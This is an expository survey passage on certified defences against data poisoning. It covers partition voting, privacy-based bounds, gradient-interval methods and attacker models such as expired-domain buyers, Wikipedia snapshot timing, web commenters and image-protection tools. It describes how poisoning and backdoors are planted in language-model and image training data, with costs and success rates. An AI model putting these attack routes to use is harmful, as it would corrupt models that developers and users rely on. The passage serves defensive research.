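A certificate is a guarantee that holds for every attack within a stated constraint. Testing a model against known attacks cannot give this guarantee, because a better attack may exist. Some certificates limit the loss of overall accuracy, such as Steinhardt and colleagues' bound for data that have passed a filter. Most of the certificates below instead prove that the model would give the same answer for a particular input, whatever the attacker did within the constraint.

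### Splitting the data and voting

The best-known certificate under a volume constraint comes from partition voting. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into disjoint parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each sample affects only one model, so k added samples can change at most k votes, whatever they contain.

Suppose 100 models classify an image, with 71 voting "cat" and 29 voting "dog". If an attacker makes 20 of the "cat" models vote "dog", "cat" still wins 51 to 49. Changing 21 produces a tie, which a fixed rule breaks. The certificate for this image is therefore 20, or 21 if the rule favours "cat". In general, the certificate is half the winner's lead, rounded down after allowing for ties.

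The proof requires that a poisoned image cannot move other images to different parts. Levine and Feizi therefore assign each image to a part using only the sum of its pixel values. If they assigned images to parts in rotation, one image inserted at the front would shift all the others and change every model. They also fix the order of the data and the random numbers in each training run, so that a part without poison always produces the same model.

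An added or deleted sample counts as one change. A replacement counts as two, because the old sample may leave one part while the new one enters another.

In the results below, the median certificate is the largest number of additions and deletions for which at least half of the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer.

| Data set | Training images | Parts | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
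|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, so a large certificate requires many parts, but more parts leave fewer images for each model. With 3,000 parts, each MNIST model trains on about 20 digits, and the vote still works well. Photographs take far more data to learn. On CIFAR-10, the best median certificate covers 0.018% of the training set, and the vote is right 70% of the time. The single networks in the earlier image experiments were right 92% to 94% of the time.

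The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can only flip labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels, and only the labels need to be divided. With 1,000 parts, this version had a median certificate of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, and the vote was right 89% of the time.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to get an input right, no defence can tolerate more than N/n poisoned samples in a training set of N, up to a constant factor. Partition voting with that learner would come close to this limit, because the defender could divide the training set into about N/n parts of n samples each. If the conjecture holds, the way to improve certificates is to find learners that need less data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite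 Aggregation* (2022) instead improves the voting scheme by reusing each sample in several models according to a fixed pattern.

Ordinary partition voting also assumes that a single poisoned sample gives the attacker full control of a model. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead calculates how many label flips each model can withstand. If every model in the example could withstand two flips, the attacker would need three for each of the 21 models, or 63 in total. With such robust models, a few large parts gave stronger guarantees than very many small ones. The calculation is exact only for sufficiently wide networks.

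Some data sets are too sparse to divide into many parts. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the method to networks of linked items, only a few of which have labels. When the attacker could alter both labels and links, the data could be divided into only about ten parts, which left almost no usable guarantee against even one poisoned label or link.

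The certificate holds for any fixed input, including one that carries a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it therefore also covers backdoor attacks, provided the trigger does not already fool the unpoisoned models. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot count the votes on triggered inputs in advance, so they cannot tell how large the certificate is for those inputs.

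Voting can help even when there is far more poison than the certificate covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that poisons 10% of a language model's preference data to promote a chosen subject. With Starbucks as the subject, the attack succeeded 24% of the time against a single model and 1.6% against a vote of 20 models. Poison on that scale probably reached all 20 parts of the data, so the certificate does not explain the result. The attack may have weakened because each model saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples, and the success of some backdoors depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data.

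### Privacy and the best possible learner

Differential privacy, a standard for protecting the people whose data a model learns from, also provides a volume guarantee. It requires training to be random and, in its simplest form, ensures that changing one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor F. An attacker who changes k samples can therefore multiply that probability by at most Fᵏ. If F = 1.05 and clean training gets an input wrong 1% of the time, changing ten samples can raise this error rate to at most 1.6%. With a hundred changed samples, the bound exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

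*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) establishes how good any defence could be for two-class problems, with no limit on the defender's computing time. The attacker knows the test input and may replace a share π of the training set with anything. The answer depends on the VC dimension v, which measures how flexible the learner's set of possible rules is. It is the largest number of inputs that these rules can label in every possible combination. For a linear classifier, v is the number of input features plus one.

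If some rule in the set is always right on clean data, the lowest error that a learner can guarantee is proportional to vπ. For example, suppose there are v rare kinds of input, each making up slightly less than a fraction π of the data, and the label of one kind reveals nothing about the others. The test input is of a rare kind with probability about vπ. When it is, the attacker can replace every training sample of that kind, so the learner has to guess and is wrong half the time. With v = 10 and π = 1%, the error is about 5%.

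Hanneke and colleagues proved that a deterministic learner can match this rate up to a constant factor. The learner can also certify its predictions against about πN replacements on all but a fraction of roughly vπ of the test inputs. The certificate guarantees that these replacements will not change the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong.

Noisy labels weaken the guarantee, because no rule is then always right. Hanneke and colleagues proved that for any deterministic learner, there is some data on which an attacker can make it err at least twice as often as the best rule. For example, a learner might predict the next toss of a nearly fair coin by choosing the side that has come up more often. Its prediction changes when heads pass 50%, so an attacker who knows the next toss can alter a few earlier ones and make the learner wrong almost every time, while the best rule is wrong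 only about half the time.

A random learner can avoid the abrupt switch by raising its probability of predicting heads gradually. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, proved that such a learner can keep its error within about √(vπ) of the best rule's, and that no learner can do much better. For one coin, v is 1, and the limit arises as follows:

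1. Even without an attack, the learner must mostly predict tails when the share of heads is √π below one half, and mostly heads when it is √π above. Otherwise it loses too much accuracy.
2. Its probability of predicting heads therefore rises by a large amount over a range of width 2√π.
3. The attacker can shift the share of heads by π. Somewhere in that range, this changes the learner's probability of predicting heads by about π/√π, which is √π.

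At π = 1%, the extra error is about 10 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. The learner of Chornomaz and colleagues picks a rule at random, favouring rules that make fewer errors on the training data. This technique comes from differential privacy. A version of this learner keeps the same guarantee even if the attacker sees the random numbers in advance.

### When every sample changes slightly

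None of these guarantees hold if the attacker may alter every sample, even slightly. Under a volume certificate, shifting one pixel by one grey level counts as much as replacing the whole image. Changing every CIFAR-10 image by at most 2/255 affects all 50 parts, but the certificate for a vote of 50 models can't exceed 25. Voting would probably fail in practice too. If the changes were those of unlearnable examples, every model would train on images with the same false cues, so a majority vote would not correct the resulting errors.

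To certify against small changes, a defender has to show that training responds to them smoothly. The defender can add random noise to the training data, train many models on different noisy copies and take a vote, so that the noise masks a small change. Levine and Feizi describe a certificate by Weber and colleagues that uses this method and limits the total ℓ2 change across the whole training set. For the 13,007 images of MNIST 1–7, the largest reported certificate was 2 pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the attacker spreads this budget evenly, each pixel can change by about a sixth of one grey level out of 255, whereas unlearnable examples use changes of 2 to 8 grey levels.

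### Tracking every model that training could reach

Abstract Gradient Training (Sosnin et al., 2024) follows an ordinary training run and computes an interval for each parameter that contains every value it could have reached on any data set the attacker might have produced. After training, the defender uses these intervals to compute the range of possible outputs for a given input. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the constraint can change the prediction.

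An ordinary update computes the gradient of the loss for each of the b samples in a batch, averages these gradients and moves the parameters the opposite way, by the average times the learning rate. The method adds four steps for each parameter:

1. For each sample i, find the highest gradient uᵢ that the unaltered sample could have at any parameter values within the current intervals. This accounts for poison in earlier batches.
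2. Find the highest gradient uᵢ′ that it could have if the attacker also moved the sample by up to r.
3. Add up all the uᵢ, then add the k largest of the differences uᵢ′ − uᵢ, and divide by b. This is the highest average gradient the attacker could cause. The lowest is found in the same way.
4. Move the lower end of the interval using the highest average gradient, and the upper end using the lowest.

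The magnitude cap r thus determines how much each difference can be, and the volume cap k how many differences count.

Suppose training on the 100-point data set starts with a slope of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1, and every batch contains all the points. Each clean point then has a gradient of −2, so the first update raises the slope to 0.2. If the attacker may move ten of the x values by up to 0.1, the gradients of those points can lie anywhere from −2.2 to −1.8. The average gradient then lies between −2.02 and −1.98, which gives an interval of 0.198 to 0.202 for the new slope. The maximum distance from 0.2 is proportional to r times k, as in the first-order analysis of small changes.

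After the second update, the method gives an interval from 0.3564 to 0.3636, but the attacker can reach only slopes from 0.3572 to 0.3628. The interval is too wide because its upper end combines the highest current slope with gradients that occur only at the lowest one. This error builds up, so the computed interval widens by at least a fifth at every step, or nearly a hundredfold over 25 steps, even though the gap between two real training runs that start from different slopes shrinks by a fifth at every step.

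For a model with many parameters, the method also overestimates what an attack could do, because it assumes the worst for every parameter at once. No real attack could achieve this, since the k samples that would raise one parameter the most are rarely those that would raise another the most. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often had to use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual to obtain useful guarantees.

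### Why arbitrary samples require clipping

If the attacker may insert arbitrary samples, the third step fails because their gradients have no upper limit. In the example, replacing one point with (10, −10) adds a sample with a gradient of 200, which is enough to cancel the whole first update.

Sosnin and colleagues solve this by clipping, which cuts every gradient entry above a chosen level κ down to κ and raises every entry below −κ to −κ. The k arbitrary samples can then add at most kκ to the sum, wherever they lie. The highest possible average gradient is

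(1/b) × (the sum of the b − k largest uᵢ + kκ).

The cap r no longer appears. With κ = 2 and k = 10, the first update leads to a slope between 0.16 and 0.20. This guarantee applies only to defenders who train with clipping, whereas the guarantee against small changes applies to ordinary training.

### Results as k and r vary

Sosnin and colleagues tested the method on several small networks. In a regression on household electricity use, the guaranteed error grew as they raised k, r or the cap on label changes. They raised k up to 10,000, which covered all the data and left the magnitude cap as the only constraint. Partition voting cannot give any guarantee in that case. Larger batches tightened the bounds because the same k samples made up a smaller share of each batch. Wider and deeper networks loosened the bounds.

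A label flip can do far more damage than a small change to an input. On a two-dimensional toy problem, flipping five labels produced intervals about as wide as slightly altering 200 inputs did.

Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans without using the rarest disease, then retrained its final layer with that disease included. Each batch held 6,000 scans, and the attacker could poison only scans of the new disease. When the attacker could change inputs by up to 0.02, the guaranteed accuracy fell below that of the original network at about 500 poisoned scans per batch. When the attacker could only flip labels, this happened at about 600, a fifth of the new scans in each batch. Beyond these points, the defender could no longer be sure that retraining had helped.

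In all these experiments, k is the number of poisoned samples per batch, so the attacker may alter many more than k samples over a full training run. This makes the results hard to compare with partition voting, which counts changes to the whole data set. In a comparison on MNIST with label flips, partition voting gave the stronger guarantee throughout, but it needed 3,000 models. Abstract Gradient Training usually takes less than twice as long as training one model normally.

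The method can also certify against backdoors without knowing the trigger, by computing the range of outputs across all triggers up to a given strength. The retinal network was very vulnerable to changes at test time. Even without poisoned data, triggers of strength 0.009 reduced its guaranteed accuracy to below 50%.

### Exact answers for very small models

In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues published a method that finds the worst possible attack exactly. It writes the choice of poison, every training update and the final test as a single optimisation problem, which a general-purpose solver then works through. The switches described at the start, written sᵢ here, encode the volume cap, since at most k of them may be 1. For a magnitude cap, the altered input must satisfy

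xᵢ − r sᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ ≤ xᵢ + r sᵢ,

and an arbitrary replacement from a domain between L and U must satisfy

xᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + L sᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ ≤ xᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + U sᵢ.

Unlike the interval method, the solver cannot combine a high slope with the gradients of a low slope, because its equations for all the updates refer to the same poisoned data.

As it searches, the solver keeps track of the most damaging attack found so far and an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. When that attack's damage equals the upper limit, the answer is exact. If time runs out first, the upper limit is still a valid certificate.

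Arbitrary replacements are harder to handle because the solver must at first assume that any sample could lie anywhere in the domain. Sosnin and colleagues reduced this difficulty by keeping the original samples separate from the k possible replacements, so that only the replacements need such loose limits.

The exact method works only on very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues used linear models with 4 to 10 input features and between 80 and 320 training samples, and gave the solver an hour for each problem. On a data set of 100 points, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack only for five label flips or fewer. The number of ways to choose which labels to flip rises from about 75 million for five labels to 1.2 billion for six. As with Abstract Gradient Training, the result also holds only for one starting point and one order of the data.

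On these problems, the earlier interval methods could guarantee only 0% accuracy. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small data sets, in which each poisoned sample has more influence than in the problems those methods were designed for. The comparison shows that the earlier bounds can be useless even where better guarantees exist, but it doesn't measure how loose they are on larger data sets, where nobody can yet compute the exact answer.

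### Learning a sequence of tasks

Developers often keep training a model as new data arrive, which gives an attacker repeated opportunities to poison it. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, asked when such a model can still converge, meaning its error goes to zero as the number of tasks T grows. The defender trains on one task at a time and penalises large departures from the previous model. The attacker may poison K of the tasks, provided the average squared size of the change to a poisoned task is at most M.

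In this setting, volume is the number of poisoned tasks and magnitude is the size of each attack. Hu and Duan add a third property, systematic shift, which means that the changes push in some direction on average instead of cancelling out like noise.

| Poisoned tasks | Size of each attack | Systematic shift | Can the defender guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed share of all tasks | Bounded | Yes | No |
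| A fixed share of all tasks | Unbounded | Yes or no | No |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Yes |
| A fixed share of all tasks | Bounded | No | Yes |

"Bounded" here means that M grows more slowly than T, and "unbounded" that it grows at least as fast.

The two negative results follow from a one-parameter problem in which each task supplies one noisy reading of the true value. If the attacker adds 0.1 to every reading, a model that learns from the readings ends up 0.1 too high. It could avoid this only by ignoring new data, but then it would never correct its initial error. This is the uniform shift that no method could detect when estimating an average. The model fails to converge, but the damage is no greater than the shift.

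If the changes are random and average to zero, the poison adds a squared error of about M/T for a defender who weights all T readings equally. With T = 1,000 and M = 1, this is 0.001. If M grows in proportion to T, the error does not shrink toward zero. No other weighting does better, because unequal weights increase the effect of the noise.

When only a fixed number K of tasks are poisoned, the defender can try to detect and discard them. A large update to the model may come from a poisoned task or from a clean task that corrects earlier poisoning, so Hu and Duan combine the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of all earlier tasks. If the result is unusually large, the defender discards both tasks and restores the model from before them. An attack small enough to escape detection can do only limited damage, and the remaining error is of order K²/T, which goes to zero as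 T grows.

Discarding tasks doesn't help if most of them are poisoned. For noise that is frequent but bounded, Hu and Duan instead adjust the penalty so that the model learns less in the directions where the noise would do the most harm.

The proofs of both positive results cover linear regression with squared error. They assume that all tasks share the same true parameters, the natural noise averages out to zero, and the attacker changes only labels. The tasks must also supply enough information about every parameter, since otherwise the model would not converge even without an attack. For frequent noise, the inputs of all tasks must also vary along the same principal directions, and the improved rate is proved only for a special case in which the most vulnerable directions stay the same over time. The negative results mean only that some problems have no guarantee, so a defender may still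 do well on others.

Hu and Duan also tested the defences on image data divided into 100 tasks. When they poisoned ten tasks with a systematic shift, the detector found all ten, both for a linear layer on top of a pretrained network and for a small network trained from scratch. They compared their defences with an existing method that stores examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. This method resisted the ten shifted attacks better than ordinary penalised training without a detector, because the stored clean examples kept the model from drifting. It did much worse under frequent noise, because it had no penalty to limit changes in the parameters that the noise affected most.

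## Which constraint fits which attacker

A certificate protects a model only if the real attacker stays within the constraint that the certificate assumes. To choose a realistic constraint, a defender can base the volume limit on which samples the attacker can reach, and the magnitude limit on who or what inspects those samples before training. An attacker can put anything in samples that nobody checks, but if a person looks at each one, the attacker can make only changes that this person would miss.

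### People who publish on the web

Developers of large models collect text and images from millions of websites. An outside attacker can alter only a few of these samples, but nobody looks closely at most of them. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows what such an attacker could do in practice.

Many image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so anyone training on them has to download the images, perhaps years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can serve any image from it. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 408 million images. The captions stay fixed, so this attacker can change inputs but not labels, though they can choose domains whose captions suit the attack.

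Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of the collection. This changed the model's classification of a chosen image to the intended label 60% of the time. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack on the two collections they checked. Maintainers can prevent it by publishing a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if the file changes at all) for every image, which reduces the permitted change to zero. Six of the data sets in the study now have such hashes.

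Someone who edits Wikipedia can reach far more samples, but only briefly, because editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But language models train on snapshots of the site, and the snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before its turn can get the text into the snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, assuming Wikipedia did not limit or ban the attacker's accounts. Holding each snapshot back for a day to include moderators' corrections would catch about 90% of malicious edits instead of 50%.

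A more recent study, by Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, considers people who post comments on other people's pages. It estimates the chance that a comment ends up in a training set in three steps:

1. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments.
2. When the researchers inserted their own text in place of those comments, 72% of the insertions survived the conversion of the page to plain text.
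3. Of the pages that remained, 5.5% passed the filters for language, length and quality.

Multiplying the three gives 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in pretraining. By the same figures, an attacker who visited only pages with comments would need about 6,300.

These numbers may be too favourable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, some of which may block automated comments. Their comments also averaged 38 words, so 250 of them contain far less text than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments.

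The filters inspect whole pages and hardly distinguish poison from ordinary comments. Pages with natural comments passed 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than pages with poisoned ones. Rewriting the text with a language model, as some developers do, is stricter. It removed poison meant to make a model write nonsense, but left about two-thirds of the poisoned claims, such as one brand being better than another. A commenter can therefore write almost anything that reads like normal text.

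### Owners who alter their own images

Artists and photographers who don't want others to train on their work can alter only their own images, which must still look right to viewers. *Glaze* (2023) describes a tool that makes image generators learn the wrong style from an artist's work. The tool creates a copy of the artwork in a different style, then alters the original until a neural network's internal features for it resemble those of the copy, while keeping the visible change below a cap. Over 92% of 1,156 artists surveyed found the changes small enough not to harm the value of their art.

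The share of the training data that an artist controls depends on who is training the model. Someone imitating the artist typically fine-tunes a model on 10 to 20 of the artist's works, so the artist may control the entire fine-tuning set. The same works are a negligible share of the hundreds of millions of images used to train a general image generator.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for this larger setting. It attacks a single concept, such as "dog", by making pictures of dogs resemble cats in the network's features. Most concepts appear in fewer than 0.04% of captions, so there are relatively few clean images to outweigh. About 100 altered images were usually enough, compared with 800 for a version of Glaze adapted to the same task. In models trained from scratch, the number needed grew in proportion to the number of clean images related to the concept,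 and averaged 2% of them. This attacker therefore faces both constraints, but the poisoned share is measured against the concept's images rather than the whole training set.

Later tests found that these protections are easy to remove. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, tested the best case for an artist, in which every image online is protected. They added random noise to the images and then enlarged them with a standard upscaling model before fine-tuning. Human judges compared the resulting imitations with ones from a model trained on unprotected art. For each of the three tools tested, including Glaze, imitations of the median artist made from protected art won more than 40% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean that protection made no difference.

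With even less effort, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) defeated all six schemes they tried in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*. They gave protected images to general-purpose image models with simple instructions such as "Denoise this image". For *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) trained a system on publicly available examples of protected images. According to the University of Cambridge, it recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the protection. Glaze's changes also follow patterns that recur across images. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) gives this as a reason why software can learn to remove them.

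The theory of small changes assumes that the trainer uses the poisoned data unaltered. Image owners cannot count on this, because they have to act first and cannot update an image once someone has downloaded it. The trainer can then choose any processing that removes the changes, and because the changes are small, removing them need not spoil the picture.

### Labellers, participants and sensors

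A labeller can change labels but not inputs. In classification, a label is either changed or not, so the only useful limit on a labeller is the number of samples they label. NIST notes that an attacker may have to flip a large share of the labels to lower overall accuracy, whereas several mislabelled samples can be enough to change a particular prediction.

Asking several people to label each sample reduces the number of labels a dishonest labeller can control. Suppose three people each sort the same 10,000 images into two classes and the majority decides. If the two honest labellers disagree on 5% of the images, the dishonest one decides only the labels of those 500.

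In federated learning, participants train a shared model on their own data and send only parameter updates to a server, which combines them. NIST classes malicious updates as model poisoning, since the attacker can send any numbers, whether or not a data set could have produced them. If the server clips every update to length at most c, the attacker faces a limit on magnitude as well as on the number of participants they control. An attacker who controls m of n participants can move the average update by at most 2mc/n, which requires replacing updates of length c with their opposites. With 10 malicious participants among 1,000 and c = 1, this is 0.02 per round, though the effect can build up over many rounds. The cap limits each update's distance from zero rather than from an honest update, so it works like an allowed domain.

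A pure magnitude constraint fits a miscalibrated sensor, which can shift every reading slightly without any attacker. The damage depends on the kind of error. In the 100-point data set, a sensor that adds 0.1 to every x lowers the slope from 1 to 100/101, or 0.990. A sensor that reads 10% too high lowers it to 0.909, the same as the worst attack on x with r = 0.1. A guarantee against that attack therefore covers both sensors, but greatly overstates the harm from the first.

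Real attackers can also exploit the way operators handle sensor drift. NIST describes attack detectors for industrial plants that operators often retrain on recent data to keep up with gradual changes in the signals. An attacker who imitates a corrupted sensor's signals during retraining can teach the detector to overlook a later attack.

| Case | Fitting constraint | Typical values | Countermeasure |
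|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer of expired domains | Volume, with captions fixed | 0.01% of images for $60 a year | Hashes of the original files |
| Wikipedia editor | Volume, within a short time window | At most a few per cent of articles | Delayed or randomly ordered snapshots |
| Web commenter | Volume, with plausible text | About 0.13% of random attempts succeed | Separate filters for comments, moderation |
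| Artist facing an imitator | Magnitude, on nearly all the fine-tuning data | 10–20 images, changes viewers accept | Noise and upscaling, denoising |
| Artists facing a general image generator | Both | About 100 images per concept | Detection and removal |
| Labeller | Volume, with inputs fixed | The share of labels one person decides | Several labels per sample, partition voting |
| Federated participant | Both | The share of participants, and the server's clipping length | Clipping, robust averaging |
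| Miscalibrated sensor | Magnitude, on every reading | The sensor's calibration error | Comparison with an accurate instrument |

For the two artist cases, the countermeasures are those of a trainer who wants to use the images against the owner's wishes.

### Common mismatches

A guarantee against small changes does not protect against an attacker who can insert new documents, because a new document has no original to stay close to. A certificate that allows only ten arbitrary samples therefore covers a web commenter, who adds new text, while one that allows slight changes to every sample does not, even though it may sound stronger.

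Research on unlearnable examples often makes the opposite mistake of assuming that an attacker who owns a few images controls the whole data set. Someone who owns 1,000 photographs in LAION-400M controls the same share of it as the simulated attacker of Carlini and colleagues, who changed a single prediction with freely chosen images. The owner could not expect small changes to 1,000 photographs to make the collection useless for training, since in the image experiments the effect disappeared when even a tenth of the images were clean.

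The assumption is more reasonable when the trainer uses only one artist's work, but older, unprotected copies may still be online. Hönig and colleagues warn that such copies make imitation much easier, though *Glaze* reports that the tool can still work when the imitator has a significant amount of unaltered art.

Researchers also often use a pixel norm as a stand-in for what a person notices. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it changes pixel values by the maximum amount at a sharp edge between black and white. Brightening a whole image by 8/255 has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 size as adding a regular pattern of light and dark dots at that strength, but viewers may notice the pattern more easily, especially in a clear sky.

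Glaze and Nightshade instead use LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. Glaze capped it at 0.05 and Nightshade at 0.07. Because LPIPS is only an estimate, asking artists directly, as in the survey for *Glaze*, is a better test. When nobody looks at the images, as in most web-scale collections, the attacker doesn't need to satisfy either measure.

### How strong an attacker to assume

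The March 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy gives little help in choosing between magnitude and volume constraints, because it places both kinds of attacker under the same capability, control over training data. For attacks on predictive models, it describes this capability as inserting or modifying a subset of the samples, without specifying how many samples or how large the changes can be. It separately lists a "label limit", which records whether the attacker can change labels.

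The main argument for assuming a strong attacker is that a guarantee against it also covers every weaker one. NIST similarly recommends studying attackers who know everything about a system in order to test it against the worst case. Defenders also tend to underestimate what their opponents will try. The original evaluation of Glaze implied, by Hönig and colleagues' measure, that at most 10% of imitations from protected art would beat those from unprotected art. When Hönig and colleagues used a different standard fine-tuning program, without trying to evade the protection, the figure was 30%.

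However, a guarantee against a very strong attacker can be useless in practice. Partition voting needs at least two models for every poisoned sample it covers. An attacker could control 40,000 LAION-400M images for $60, and a guarantee against all of them would take at least 80,000 models, each trained on about 5,000 images. This holds even if the defender assigns images to models by web address, so that a replaced image stays in the same part. Covering only 1,000 replaced images would still take at least 2,000 models.

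Strict checks also remove good data. When Carlini and colleagues re-downloaded a collection of 3.3 million images after five years, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing, but a defender who enforced the hashes would have to discard them all. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass it.

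The right assumption about the attacker therefore depends on the claim. Anyone who claims that a defence works should assume an attacker at least as strong as any the defence is likely to face, while a claim that an attack is a practical threat should rest on no more access than real attackers have. Letting an attacker alter every training image is a demanding test for a defence, but it is weak evidence of what the owner of a few photographs can achieve.

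### Limits on time and cost

Neither constraint fits an attacker who can produce more poison with almost no extra effort. Someone who posts ten malicious pages can often post ten thousand, so any fixed k may be too low. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* proposes limiting the attacker's time instead. Earliness measures how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration measures the time between the first and last poisoned samples. Within those periods, the attacker may add or remove any number of samples.

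The paper's defence, temporal aggregation, trains one model per period on recent data and takes a majority vote of the latest models' outputs. Suppose a company trains a model each month on the previous two months of data, and the latest 25 models all give the same answer. An attack that began in the last 12 months can affect at most 12 of them, so it can't change the majority answer. An earlier attack can also affect at most 12 models if it lasted 11 months or less, because each month's data go into two models.

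This guarantee relies on older models for protection, which makes it harder to adapt when the data changes. A model trained before a category existed cannot vote for it, and in the paper's test data, 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, most of the 41 categories appeared in only some of the months.

The method also assumes that attackers cannot choose the dates on their samples. This is realistic for news headlines and for an attacker who edits Wikipedia just before a snapshot. It fails for expired domains if the defender uses the dates from the original list, because the attacker can put a new image behind an address the list dated years earlier. Dating each image by its download time would avoid this, but if the defender downloads everything at once, all the data fall into one period and the vote offers no protection.

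A limit on cost is easier to apply to such an attacker. Carlini and colleagues ranked expired domains by price per image, which shows how much of each collection a given sum would buy. For LAION-400M, $1,000 would have bought at least 0.05% of the images, about 200,000. A defender can use such figures to turn an attacker's likely budget into a value of k, and to compare defences by how much they raise the price of an attack. But the limit depends on accurate prices, has to be recalculated as more domains expire, and doesn't apply to someone who already owns a popular website.
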